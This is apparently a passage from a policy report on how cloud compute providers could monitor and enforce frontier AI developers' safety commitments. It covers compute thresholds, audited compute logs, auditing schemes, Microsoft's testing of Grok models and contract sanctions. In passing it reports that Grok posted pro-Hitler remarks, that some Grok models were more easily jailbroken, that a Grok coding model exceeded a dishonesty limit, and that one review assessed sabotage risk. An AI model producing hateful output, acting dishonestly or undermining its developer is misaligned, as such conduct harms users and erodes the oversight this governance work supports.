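The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 uses 10^26 to define a frontier model. The cluster in the example would pass the European threshold in less than three days and the Californian one in 29.

The provider doesn't need an accurate utilisation figure to see this. The total would be 2.3 × 10^26 operations at 30% utilisation and 3.9 × 10^26 at 50%, both well above either threshold. Accuracy matters more for a customer close to a threshold. If the developer had rented the same chips for only 30 days, it would have done about 1.04 × 10^26 operations at 40% utilisation but 0.78 × 10^26 at 30%.

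Providers can measure how much computation a developer uses instead of relying on an assumption about it. Built-in counters record how many instructions a chip has carried out, and the provider can also measure power use and the flow of data to and from memory. When a provider can't read the counters because the customer controls all the software on the machines, it can still make a rough estimate from power and network data.

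Each of these totals is an upper limit for any single job. A total of 3.1 × 10^26 could be one large training run, three smaller ones or three months of answering customers' questions. The provider needs workload classification to tell which it was.

The number of operations may not be the right thing to measure. Frazier and Reddie (2025), in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, object that small models in sensitive settings can do as much harm as large ones, and that better algorithms let developers do more with less compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* defends looking at large models first because more capable models are likely to have dangerous abilities that nobody has yet observed. Voluntary safety frameworks mostly tie safeguards to what a model can do, and a provider can't tell from an operation count whether a model can help someone make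 a biological weapon. But a high count is a sign that the customer may soon have a new model to test, so it is a good time for the provider to ask for the results.

### Which promises leave a trace

A provider can check a promise to pause training better than any other promise. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, describes a full pause as the simplest rule to enforce. The government could, for example, require companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers. A provider would soon notice if a cluster meant to serve customers had little internet traffic and ran at a steady rate for weeks.

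Most pledges to pause have been narrower than this. The one that Anthropic dropped, for example, depended on whether a model had crossed a capability threshold. A provider could have seen that a large training run was continuing, but it would have needed the developer's test results to tell whether the run breached the pledge. A pause in large runs also leaves researchers free to improve their methods in small experiments. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns that these unused improvements could cause a sudden jump in capabilities when training resumes.

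Limits on internal use are much harder to observe. A developer might promise to keep a new model away from its own researchers until it has finished safety tests. AI Futures Project suggests a rule that companies may use only models at least nine months old for AI research. According to Lifland, anyone checking such a delay would have to:

- make sure that no machine doing internal work is running a restricted model;
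- separate internal work from work for customers;
- make sure that models already on sale aren't doing the company's AI research by a back door;
- account for all the company's compute.

A cloud company could help with the last item. It might also be able to guess from network traffic whether requests come from outside the developer, but it normally can't see which model answers them or what the answers are used for.

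When a developer promises to delay a release, the public can usually see whether the model is on sale. A provider might learn a little earlier if the developer sets aside thousands of chips for customers before any announcement. The provider would still have to guess which model the chips were for, unless the developer sold the model through the provider's platform. A quiet release to a few selected customers might not change the usage data enough for the provider to notice.

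Securing the weights is partly the provider's job. It controls the locks, guards, firewalls and software built into the hardware, while the developer decides which employees can reach the weights and trains them in security. Heim and colleagues judge that good practice on both sides protects against most opportunistic attackers but almost certainly not against state-backed hackers. A provider could confirm that it has done its part without publishing anything useful to a thief. This confirmation would be useful because Wang and colleagues found the least public evidence on weight security.

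Tests for dangerous capabilities are the hardest part of a developer's work for a provider to detect. In a typical test, the developer gives the model questions or tasks and grades its output, which is ordinary inference. Heim and colleagues conclude that a provider cannot verify that a customer ran a particular evaluation without direct access to the customer's code and data. At most, it could compare the developer's stated testing period with when its chips were used for training and for serving customers. If a developer announced that it had tested a model for six weeks, but its chips went from training to serving customers within two days, the provider would have reason to ask why. The developer might have a good explanation, such as having run the tests on another company's machines.

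### Proving that someone ran a test

Heim and colleagues describe how confidential computing might also let a developer prove to its provider that it had run a test, without handing over the model. Some processors, including Nvidia's H100 and server chips from AMD and Intel, have a sealed area that the cloud operator can't see into. The developer would run an agreed test there, and the hardware would confirm which program had run and what result it gave. The provider would learn only the result. In 2024 these techniques were still in development, and nobody had fully validated them in commercial use.

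Work from 2025 and 2026 has refined the idea more than it has solved the problem. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell confidential computing, but to help customers keep their data from the cloud company. Proving things to that company is a different use of the same hardware. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues still recommend that the government speed up development of technology for verifying what AI companies do, which suggests that the technology isn't ready.

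War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* looks at the same difficulty between states. In 1963 the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year to enforce a ban on nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. Inspections would have reassured both governments but also given each a chance to spy on the other. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that required inspections. AI developers have a commercial version of this worry when their provider is also a competitor, as Google and Microsoft are. A provider that learned more about a customer's safety tests might also learn more about the customer's next product.

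### Audited compute logs

In November 2026 Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposed to start from the developer's own records and bring in an auditor to check them. They call the result a verified compute allocation disclosure. It would show how much of its compute a company spends on making its models more capable, so that the public could tell whether a company that claimed to be slowing down really was. The scheme has four steps:

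1. **Logging.** The company records every job on its chips, with the type of chip and the hours used. For research jobs it also records who owns the job, the code and data, and any AI agent that started it. For inference it records the model, the amount of text processed and whether the output feeds into training. It keeps transcripts too, unless it has agreed not to retain that customer's data.
2. **Classification.** The company converts the hours of different chips into a common unit. It then sorts the jobs, partly with AI and partly by hand, into those that improve capabilities and those that don't. Work that helps both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities work. The company also estimates how much of its hardware stands idle.
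3. **Disclosure.** It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, together with its methods, an estimate of the error and any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. It also describes a random sample of the projects that it classed as unrelated to capabilities, for example 30 of them.
4. **Verification.** A third-party auditor checks the disclosure.

In the proposal's example of a company that isn't slowing down, capabilities research takes 64% of compute, and customer requests that the company later uses for training take 2%. Other customer requests take 19%, misuse-monitoring software takes 4%, other research takes 4%, and 7% is idle. In the matching example of a company that has slowed down, capabilities take 20%, compared with the combined 66% in the first example, and customers get 51%.

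Lifland, who works on the same proposal, explains that an auditor must check whether the company used the compute the auditor can see as it claims, and whether the company has more that the auditor can't see. To check the first, AI Futures Project wants auditors to have nearly as much access as a trusted employee. They would need that access because the log's category of internal inference covers safety evaluations, coding agents and the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning. These can look alike from outside, and only someone who can read the log entries and the code behind them could tell them apart.

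Dean and Larsen think that the basic version of their scheme is too weak to verify a slowdown, since a company under pressure would have strong reasons to misreport. They argue that additional measures could keep the error to about 6% even under that pressure. This is their own estimate for a system that nobody has built yet. If it means 6% of all compute, a company that reported using 15% of its compute on capabilities might actually be using 21%. In the example of 100,000 chips, 6% of the total would be 1.9 × 10^25 operations, which is enough to train a model above the European threshold. An error of this size would matter little when showing that a company had cut its capabilities research from 66% to 20%, but it is much too big to show that a company had done no large training run at all.

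In a blog version with the same title, Larsen and Dean (2026) say they published quickly because they think the situation is urgent, and that they aren't very confident in any given detail. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (a period in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves) by a year.

The compute provider's billing data would be useful to such an auditor because the developer doesn't control it. In the example, 100,000 chips over 90 days come to 216 million chip-hours. If the developer's log showed only 200 million, the auditor would know that 16 million were missing, enough for 2.3 × 10^25 operations at the same speed and utilisation. The auditor could make this comparison using invoices, without the provider having to look at the developer's code or judge its conduct. This is probably the cheapest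 and least intrusive check a cloud company could perform.

Companies have begun to publish similar disclosures for other reasons. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic broke down its $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 in its IPO filing. Most of it went to research and development, and the company estimated that less than a third went to serving customers. This split doesn't separate safety research from capabilities work. But Dean and Larsen want the disclosures they propose to move into financial reports eventually, because a company can face legal liability for false statements there.

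### Compute that the provider never sees

No outside provider can watch what Google, Meta or xAI does in its own data centres. Heim and colleagues would apply the same rules to this internal use, but they recognise that a company has little reason to report itself, so they suggest whistleblower protections or direct inspection by a regulator. Close financial ties between a provider and a developer create a milder form of this problem, because both gain from fast progress and might agree to submit a false report.

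Developers that rent compute often use several suppliers. Anthropic has long used both Amazon and Google, and now also uses SpaceX. It reportedly pays SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month, according to TechRadar's *Sell compute because we can't compete*. That is roughly twice Downing's figure for Anthropic's average monthly compute bill in the first half of 2026, so the share of a developer's work that one supplier can observe can change considerably within a year. Google, which rents compute to Anthropic, itself reportedly pays SpaceX $800 million a month for compute.

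When a run is split across providers, each can count only the operations on its own machines. If four providers handled equal shares of a run of 3.1 × 10^26 operations, each would count less than 0.8 × 10^26 and might conclude that the run was below California's threshold. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record the rate of computation as well as the total, since a high rate can reveal a large run even when part of it is elsewhere.

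They also doubted that a developer could easily hide a frontier run by splitting it among providers. In 2024 the chips for a large run had to be in one place, few companies had enough of them, and each new generation of models needed about ten times as much compute as the last. If the legal threshold were just above the compute used for existing models, a developer would have needed more than ten large providers to keep every part of the next run below it. This reasoning applies less well to internal use or safety testing, which need far fewer chips and can easily be done elsewhere.

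Providers could address this by pooling their records. Heim and colleagues recommend a technical system for comparing usage across providers without revealing customers' secrets, but warn that sharing details of training runs could raise antitrust problems. An independent auditor could probably avoid most of these problems by collecting invoices from each provider separately, since the providers would not see one another's data.

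### American rules on identifying customers

The US government has tried to make cloud companies find out who their customers are. An executive order from Trump's first term dealt with foreigners who used American cloud services for cyberattacks, and in October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 extended the idea to AI. It called for cloud companies to report any foreign customer that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who owned a cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, exactly the top speed of the 100,000-chip cluster in the example, had to report its location. Developers had to report their own large training runs, the security of their weights and the results of certain safety tests, but the order didn't specify how anyone would verify the reports.

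In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a detailed rule that would have required cloud companies to verify the identity of all foreign customers. They would also have had to report foreign training runs for large models that might help with cyberattacks, including the customer's name, address, source of payment and internet addresses. A telecommunications advisory committee had already criticised the plan to identify every foreign customer, because it thought this would do little against cyberattacks and would harm privacy and American cloud companies' business. Lu points out that the draft made reporting depend on what a model could do but didn't explain how a cloud company was supposed to find out.

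Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. The Commerce Department had not finalized the rule by then, and Lu's article still described it as a draft in autumn 2025. In California, SB 1047, a bill introduced in February 2024, would have required operators of large clusters to identify customers who could train a frontier model, but the governor vetoed it.

Even in full force, the federal rule for cloud companies would have done little to help enforce OpenAI's or Anthropic's promises, because it covered only foreign customers. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend it to American developers so that the government could compare a developer's own reports with its provider's records. Frontier developers are easy to identify anyway, since there are only a few of them and their cloud companies know who they are.

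### Encryption, contracts and the Constitution

Cloud companies promise their customers considerable privacy, and Lu describes how the three largest providers protect it. Microsoft encrypts data in storage and in transit, and lets customers hold their own keys. Amazon offers a confidential computing system that limits its staff to a small set of maintenance commands, none of which can access customer data. Google encrypts all stored customer content by default. Each company's policies also limit when employees may look at customer data. A provider that wanted to read its customers' code to check whether they were keeping their safety commitments would first have to change these terms, and it might lose customers who chose it for its privacy.

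Providers already analyse usage data for billing, maintenance and fraud prevention. Heim and colleagues think providers could also use it to check on AI work without departing much from their existing policies, as long as their terms of service clearly explained what they collected and why.

The Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches by the government, not by private companies, so American constitutional law also distinguishes between monitoring that a company chooses to do and monitoring that the government compels. A cloud company that studied its customers' power use for its own reasons would mainly need to consider its contracts and ordinary privacy law. If the government required the monitoring, Lu argues, a court might treat the company as an agent of the government, particularly if the company had no independent purpose for it. This could be a problem for a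 scheme such as the White House Accord, because if officials asked cloud companies to check on the signatories, a developer might argue that the government had in effect compelled the checks.

The Constitution protects some kinds of data more than others. Courts have often held that people lose much of their privacy in information they hand to another company, and Lu expects this doctrine to apply to usage figures such as processing power and training time. She thinks encrypted content is different because a customer that encrypts its data and keeps the keys has taken deliberate steps to keep others out, so it can reasonably expect privacy even on someone else's computers.

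Lu also considers the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. She thinks the government can probably require cloud companies to report routine facts about compute, but would have a weaker case for requiring them to give subjective opinions, such as whether a customer's model is dangerous, or to write software that breaks their own encryption. She bases the last point on the view that computer code can be a form of expression. Her article is a student's legal analysis, and judges might well disagree with parts of it. The data she thinks the government could lawfully demand are largely the same data that Heim and colleagues say providers already have.

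A provider that wanted to monitor developers voluntarily could ask for their consent in its terms of service. Lu argues that, in a dispute over a government search, the value of that consent would depend on how specific and clear the terms were. A clause that listed the billing, power and network data the provider would analyse, and the promises it would check against them, would be easier to defend than a general right to monitor customers for safety.

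## Whether cloud platforms have the expertise to judge compliance

Cloud companies that sell other developers' models have to decide whether each model is safe enough to offer. Enforcing a voluntary commitment requires a separate judgement about whether the developer did what it promised. A developer may skip a promised test and still release a harmless model, or fully follow a weak safety framework and still release a dangerous one.

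Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, distinguish compliance reviews from adequacy reviews. In a compliance review, an outsider checks whether a company follows its own framework. In an adequacy review, the outsider checks whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough to control the risks. A platform's decision to host a model is narrower than either, since it concerns one finished product and the platform's own customers.

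| | Is the model safe enough to host? | Did the developer keep its promise? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The platform's own | The text of the developer's framework on the relevant date |
| Main evidence | The finished model | Records of what the developer did, and when |
| Useful documents | Model card, published test results | Internal test reports, approval emails, board minutes, system logs |
| Skills | Red-teaming, running benchmarks, building filters | Auditing, interviewing staff, interpreting vague commitments, and enough AI knowledge to follow the tests |
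| Who holds the evidence | The platform, once it hosts the model | The developer |

### Grok 4 on Microsoft's platform

The best-documented example of a platform hesitating over a model is Microsoft's handling of xAI's Grok 4. Microsoft had been quick to add the previous version, Grok 3, to Azure AI Foundry (now Microsoft Foundry). *Announcing Grok 3 and Grok 3 Mini on Azure AI Foundry* (2025) records that a free preview opened on 19 May 2025. Elon Musk appeared in the keynote of Microsoft's developer conference that day.

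xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, days after the Grok chatbot had posted a series of pro-Hitler remarks on Musk's social network X. Microsoft puts most of OpenAI's new models on its platform as soon as they come out, but this time it held back. Warren (2025), in *Microsoft is cautiously onboarding Grok 4 following Hitler concerns*, an article for The Verge, reported that the posts had caused alarm inside the company just as it was preparing the launch. Microsoft's testers spent July red-teaming the model, and an unnamed source described some of their early reports as "very ugly". By 7 August Microsoft was preparing a private preview for a handful of customers. It declined to give Warren a statement from a named spokesperson, so this part of the story depends on anonymous sources.

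Microsoft opened Grok 4 to customers in general on 29 September, 82 days after xAI released it. Microsoft wrote in *Grok 4 is now available in Azure AI Foundry* (2025) that it had worked with xAI over the previous month on "responsible design" and had put the model through "a suite of safety tests and compliance checks". It turned on its harmful-content filter, Azure AI Content Safety, by default. Microsoft did not label the model "generally available", meaning ready for production use, until 27 February 2026, according to *Grok 4.0 Goes GA in Microsoft Foundry and Grok 4.1 Fast Arrives* (Moneypenny, 2026).

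Microsoft's model card, *Grok 4* (2025), is consistent with what Warren's sources told him. Microsoft found the model "less aligned" than the other models it had evaluated and sold directly on Azure. Grok 4 was more likely to produce harmful content and scored lower on benchmarks for safety and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards). Microsoft warned that its filter might not cover every kind of harm and told customers to run their own tests before using the model in production.

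Later versions of Grok also did badly in Microsoft's tests. The table draws on Moneypenny's post and three further model cards from Microsoft: *grok-4-20-reasoning*, *grok-4.3* and *grok-4.6*.

| Model | Microsoft's published finding | Safeguards | Status on the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | "Less aligned" than other models | Filter on by default; customers advised to add safety instructions | Generally available |
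| Grok 4.1 Fast | May show increased risks in safety tests | A safety prompt that customers cannot switch off | Preview at launch |
| Grok 4.20 | "Less safe"; jailbreaks succeed more often | Customers must use safety instructions and the filter | Generally available |
| Grok 4.3 | "Less safe"; jailbreaks succeed more often | Customers must use safety instructions and the filter | Preview |
| Grok 4.6 | None on the card in late August 2026 | None specified on the card | Preview |

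Microsoft may have run the tests that are missing from the last row and not published the results. SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) reports its own tests of Grok 4.6 in areas including cyberattacks, biology and jailbreaks.

Microsoft's testers could evidently tell that one developer's models were riskier than the rest, and the company published the finding next to a product it was selling. But after the restricted preview of 2025, Microsoft left customers to manage most of the risk. It first advised them to use safeguards and later required it, while conceding that these safeguards "will probably not mitigate all the risks". Microsoft made Grok 4.20 generally available despite a "less safe" finding.

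None of the cards gives a score below which Microsoft would refuse a model. It is also unclear what changed between July and September 2025. xAI may have improved the model, or Microsoft may have decided that a filter and a warning were enough. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft adds Grok 4 to Azure AI Foundry following cautious trials* noted that Oracle also offered Grok 4 at the time and that Amazon Bedrock did not. The article gave no reason for Amazon's decision, which may have had nothing to do with safety.

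Microsoft didn't explain what its "compliance checks" covered, and its announcement doesn't mention xAI's safety framework. The announcement does list Grok Code Fast 1, the coding model that exceeded the framework's limit on dishonesty, among the models already on the platform. A platform team that already tests for jailbreaks could easily check that limit by running one benchmark on the finished model, though testing can't settle whether the limit covers coding models. Microsoft may have looked into this privately, but nothing it published suggests that xAI's limits played any part in its decisions.

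### Who has the skills, and who has the evidence

Microsoft, Google and Amazon all train their own models, so they employ people who know how to test for dangerous capabilities. Google publishes results of such tests for its Gemini models, and Amazon has done so for its Nova Premier model. Nvidia maintains garak, a free tool that probes language models for weaknesses. But a company that only rents out chips never has to decide whether a customer's model belongs in a catalogue, so its ordinary business doesn't require a team of model testers.

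Even a strong team can judge only what it is able to see. Homewood and colleagues sort the evidence for a compliance review into four kinds and rate how confidential each item is:

- Structural evidence, such as organisation charts and board minutes, describes how the company means to govern itself.
- Procedural evidence, such as process documents and approval emails, helps a reviewer see whether the company has put those intentions into practice.
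- Operational evidence comes from watching the work itself, for example through staff interviews and step-by-step walkthroughs.
- Technical evidence includes test results, system logs and details of how the company trained the model.

The only public items on their list are the company's public statements and ordinary access to the model. They rate test results, logs and training details as highly confidential. A platform that hosts a model has it on its own servers, which most outside testers don't, but hosting alone doesn't give the platform the right to read the developer's internal reports. The Microsoft team that found Grok 4.3 "less safe" could not have worked out from the model alone whether xAI had carried out a promised test before a particular stage of training. The team would need a contract that gave it the records.

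Independent testers have much the same problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) surveyed outside assessments of frontier AI as of December 2025. Most assessors had only the access that any user has. They focused more on what models could do than on how companies managed risk.

A platform that obtained the documents would still need people who know how to audit. Homewood and colleagues compared six types of firm that might review compliance. They rated the Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) low on knowledge of AI but high on everything else. They rated specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which test frontier models, high on AI but low on compliance reviews, because these firms had never conducted any. A cloud company's safety team probably resembles the specialist evaluators, but it may also work for a competitor of the developer.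 Homewood and colleagues suggest combining firms, for example by having an accounting firm hire an evaluator as a subcontractor.

Much of the work of judging compliance is turning vague commitments into things a reviewer can check. In one example, a company wants the safety case for a model (a structured argument that it is safe enough) to remain accurate after release. This objective becomes five controls, which include naming two employees to monitor the safety case, reviewing possible threats every quarter and holding a meeting after each release. The reviewer then tests a random selection of the controls. Grading the original commitments directly takes less work but leaves much more room for disagreement. If a commitment is too vague, the reviewer may have to report that there isn't enough information to decide. A platform that wanted to enforce several developers' promises would have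 to repeat this work for each framework.

### Letting an auditor judge and the provider act

A cloud provider could avoid most of this work by leaving the judgement to an external auditor and acting only on the result. The developer would then show its records to one outside organisation instead of every company that rents it chips, which matters for security. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020.

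Nobody has yet built such a scheme for AI safety promises. One that combined the auditing proposals with the kind of contracts that card networks use might work like this:

1. The contract between provider and developer names a dated version of the safety framework and lists the commitments that count.
2. Before the review starts, the auditor turns each commitment into controls, and the developer has a chance to object to the interpretation.
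3. The auditor examines the evidence and shows the developer its draft findings, so that the developer can correct factual errors.
4. The auditor sends the provider a short certificate, while the full report stays with the developer's board.
5. If the developer disputes a finding, an arbitrator decides within a fixed time.
6. The provider applies whatever remedy the contract sets for a confirmed breach.

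The certificate would have to state which version of the framework the auditor used, what period the review covered and how much evidence the auditor saw. It would also list each commitment as kept, broken or impossible to determine. The contract would need a rule for commitments the auditor could not determine. If these had no consequences, a developer could escape enforcement by writing vague commitments or keeping poor records, but counting them as breaches would give the developer good reason to promise less.

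Technology companies already advertise that they have met a security standard but show the audit report only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. Homewood and colleagues suggest that an AI developer could share a summary of its compliance review with business customers on similar terms. A compute provider could ask for the same summary.

#### How much a certificate would prove

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI in general. Level 2, their near-term goal for the most advanced developers, requires more access to confidential information and a broader look at the company. At level 4, the auditor could rule out significant deception,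 but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

A provider could reasonably act on a breach found in a level 1 audit without treating a pass as proof of compliance. The company chooses which documents to hand over at level 1, so a pass may only mean that it withheld the awkward ones. A breach found in the documents it did hand over is much more credible, since the company had every reason to present itself well.

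Certificates also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its systems, and they want findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. Homewood and colleagues suggest a review every 12 months for companies that want to go beyond the minimum. Microsoft added at least five versions of Grok to its platform in the 11 months from September 2025, so several releases could easily come between annual reviews. A review before each major release would suit this pace better, though developers would probably resist the delay.

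The arbitration step exists because a fairly accurate auditor can still make many mistaken accusations. Suppose an auditor checks 200 commitments, of which developers have broken 20. It catches 16 of the 20 and wrongly reports breaches of 9 (5%) of the 180 that developers kept. Only 16 of its 25 findings (64%) are correct. If arbitration overturns 6 of the mistaken findings and 1 of the correct ones, 15 of the remaining 18 (83%) are correct. The provider avoids punishing six innocent developers but also fails to punish one that broke a commitment, assuming each finding concerns a different company.

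Homewood and colleagues consider a gentler arrangement for companies that commission their own reviews. The company would promise in advance to delay certain actions if it failed in key areas, but it could choose which of the reviewer's findings to accept. This might make companies more willing to try a review. It wouldn't work for third-party enforcement, because the developer could reject any finding that would harm its interests.

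#### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The company under review usually chooses and pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as warnings of what can happen when auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients. Frontier AI has only a few large potential clients, so a specialist auditor could hardly avoid depending on them. An evaluator that also sells model tests to the developer has another reason to stay on good terms with it.

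To counter this, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want a non-profit body with government-approved standards to supervise auditors and revoke the accreditation of bad ones. They call for other ways of paying auditors but don't settle on one in their main recommendations.

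An auditor chosen by the provider would be free of the developer's influence, but a provider that sells competing models might prefer a harsh auditor. It might be better for an independent body to assign auditors from an accredited list and collect the fees from developers. This requires enough qualified auditors, and Brundage and colleagues name a shortage of auditors as one of the most urgent problems.

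A heavy penalty may make any auditor's job harder. Homewood and colleagues warn that employees may withhold information from a reviewer for fear of retaliation or to protect their pay, especially if everyone gains from a successful release. If the company could lose its computing power over an adverse finding, employees would have even more reason to stay silent. Anonymous interviews and whistleblower protection would help, as would a milder first penalty that gave the company time to fix the problem.

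### What auditors have examined so far

By May 2025 Anthropic and G42, a UAE technology company, had committed to commissioning outside reviews of whether they followed their frameworks. Few audits of any kind had taken place by the end of that year. Brundage and colleagues wrote that frontier AI auditing, in the rigorous sense they propose, did not yet exist. They counted METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk (the danger that a model might undermine its developer's work) among the first audits to reach level 1. An outside group had also reviewed OpenAI's safety work for gpt-oss, a model with publicly available weights, and OpenAI and Anthropic had tested each other's systems. These reviews and tests mostly covered particular models or risks, so a cloud provider could not have used them to judge whether a developer had kept its commitments as a whole.

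The White House Accord will bring in more auditors. But according to CNA, the White House described the auditor's job as monitoring "model safety" and left compliance with the Accord for a committee of each company's board to review. A cloud provider that wanted independent confirmation that a company had kept its promises would have to ask for it separately.

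## How compute contracts could punish a broken promise

A compute provider that has proof of a broken promise still needs a contract that lets it respond. Its response could range from a letter to permanently cutting off the developer. Drastic responses also hurt the developer's customers, who didn't make the promise.

### Six sanctions, from a letter to termination

The times in the table are rough estimates for a large cloud company.

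| Sanction | What it stops | How fast it works | Who else it harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of breach | Nothing directly, but it starts any deadline in the contract | The same day | Nobody |
| Demand for evidence | Nothing directly, but it makes a skipped test harder to hide | Days or weeks | Nobody, unless the records leak |
| Refusal to host a model | Sales of that model through one platform | At once for a new model, weeks for one already on sale | Business customers who use or want the model |
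| Cap on new capacity | Growth, including larger training runs | Months | Users, who may face tighter limits |
| Suspension | Training, customer service or both on this provider's machines | Minutes or hours | Everyone who relies on the model, if it covers customer service |
| Termination | All work on this provider's machines | Usually after a notice period | The same users, for longer |

A provider can send a notice and a demand for evidence at almost no cost, so a developer can expect to receive them. Neither puts much pressure on the developer by itself. They mainly create a record that the provider will need if the dispute reaches a court or an arbitrator.

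A cloud platform that refuses to host a model closes one of the developer's sales channels. Microsoft kept Grok 4 from most of its customers for 82 days in 2025, but xAI had already released the model elsewhere.

A cap on new capacity hurts a fast-growing developer within months. If a developer rents 100,000 chips and plans to add 10% a month, a six-month cap leaves it with 100,000 instead of about 177,000. No customer suddenly loses access, and the provider keeps all of its current income. The provider gives up only the extra sales, and if chips are scarce, it can sell that capacity to someone else.

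Suspension is the only strong sanction fast enough to stop a training run that is under way. If the developer trains on one cluster and serves customers from another, the provider can suspend only the training cluster, so that hospitals, banks and programmers keep the model they already use. But if the developer's safety researchers work on the training cluster, suspending it also stops their work.

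A long notice period takes away much of the force of termination, the penalty that sounds most frightening. In the earlier example, a developer that needed ten months to replace its provider lost $10 billion. If the provider must give three months' notice, the developer is without a provider for only seven months and loses $7.3 billion. Even if the provider were certain to act, termination could then deter the breach only if finding a replacement took at least 6.3 months, compared with 3.3 months without notice.

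In a guide for companies that buy AI businesses, Mondaq warns that chips remain scarce and that a customer who loses reserved capacity may not get comparable terms elsewhere within a reasonable time. Switching providers can also take a lot of engineering work if the customer has built its software around one provider's own chips and networks.

### What cloud contracts require today

Cloud companies' acceptable-use policies set out what customers may not do. In a statement about its work for Israel's defence ministry, Microsoft (2025) said its rules forbid any use of its cloud and AI services that "inflicts harm on individuals or organizations" or affects people in ways the law prohibits. The rules also require "core responsible AI practices", such as human oversight and access controls.

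The summary doesn't mention a duty to follow a published safety framework. Microsoft could argue that a developer that ignores its own framework isn't following responsible practices, but the developer could reply that it never agreed in this contract to be bound by the framework. The ban on harm is no easier to apply. A promised test is meant to find problems before they cause harm, but a developer that skips it may harm nobody and break no law until something goes wrong.

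Frontier developers negotiate their own contracts, which are mostly confidential, so one of them may contain a stricter term. The restrictions Mondaq tells buyers to look for suggest that contracts normally limit the use of model weights and training data, ban particular uses of AI, and give the provider access to usage data. Some contracts also restrict use by the provider's competitors, and many let the provider suspend service. Mondaq does not list a duty to keep safety promises. But a provider that already has access to usage data and the right to suspend service would need to add only the promise and a way to judge whether it has been kept.

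### SpaceX's claim over Anthropic's compute

A post by Elon Musk is the closest any compute provider has come to announcing a safety condition for a frontier developer. On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. SpaceX had acquired the data centre when it acquired xAI. The capacity allowed Anthropic to raise usage limits for its Opus models, according to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026).

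Three months after calling Anthropic "evil", Musk wrote that he had spent a lot of time with its senior staff, asking how they made sure that its model Claude was good for humanity, and that they had impressed him. He added that SpaceX would rent compute to AI companies that were "taking the right steps", but reserved the right to "reclaim the compute if their AI engages in actions that harm humanity". In *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, Willison (2026) presumed that Musk himself would decide what counted as harm and called this "a new form of supply chain risk" for Anthropic.

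The contract may not contain any such right. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, noted that the press release did not mention one and that it was unclear whether the contract did. Gene Munster, an investor she interviewed, thought the wording mattered less than "who's running the provision". He put the odds of the deal lasting two more years at 80%.

#### How long the lease lasts

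SpaceX had to disclose some terms of its computing deal with Anthropic because it was about to sell shares to the public. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported that, according to SpaceX's registration statement of 20 May, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or nearly $45 billion in all, and either side could end the agreement with 90 days' notice. The published summary of terms did not tie this right to any harm.

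A week later Musk contradicted the usual reading of the deal, writing that SpaceX had "not committed to leasing Colossus for years". He described a 180-day lease that either side could cancel with 90 days' notice "thereafter". CNA's *Musk says SpaceX did not commit to long-term Colossus lease with Anthropic* quotes his explanation that SpaceX had asked for the short term and might need the chips back "if compute gets super tight". He promised Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp". The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* puts the value of a six-month deal at no more than $7.5 billion unless the companies extended it.

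SpaceX then amended its prospectus. Under the new text, either party could give 90 days' notice of termination after an initial three months, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*. The deal would therefore last at least about six months, which fits Musk's figure of 180 days. His wording could also mean a minimum of nine months, if neither party may give notice until the 180 days are over, but the prospectus is the better guide.

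The two companies enlarged the deal several times between May and October. Anthropic's prospectus, made public on 26 October, put the most it would pay at $120.5 billion through 2029. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) reports that neither side can cancel before initial periods end in January and March 2027. After that, either side can again end each agreement with 90 days' notice, so the earliest the agreements could end is around late April and late June 2027.

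In November an unconfirmed summary of an Anthropic meeting with analysts circulated on X, saying that the deal would not continue past mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX was willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, he told an interviewer that Anthropic would probably want much more compute. He also returned to his condition, saying he would end the contracts "if I feel Anthropic is doing something really terrible for the world", according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Names 2 Anthropic Favorites Ahead Of Its IPO*. As of mid-November, nobody had reported a cancellation notice from either side.

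#### Why this is weak enforcement

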